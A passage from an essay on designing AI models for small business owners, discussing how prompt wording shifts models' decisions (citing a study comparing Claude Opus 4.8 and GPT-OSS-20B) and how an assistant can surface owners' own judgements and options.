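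Designers can also measure how much the wording matters. Pochampally put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, but shifted GPT-OSS-20B's rate by as much as 52.5. A developer could do the same with people, by giving different owners different versions of a question and discarding the versions that push them towards one answer. If a single owner answers the two questions about rent inconsistently, she may not have made up her mind, or the plans may be on a par for her. The assistant should then show her both answers and let her decide, because averaging them without telling her would again replace her judgement.

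Somebody still has to choose which wordings to compare, so the designer always has some influence, but it can be much smaller. If two reasonable wordings produce different answers from 5 owners in 100, the designer's choice of wording determines the result for only those five, whereas the designer's default would determine it for all 100 if the assistant never asked.

The list of options is harder to check this way, because an owner can't object that a plan is missing if she hasn't thought of it. The assistant offered to replace wages, pay bills or divide the money equally. It could also have suggested asking Rosa, Tom and Wei.
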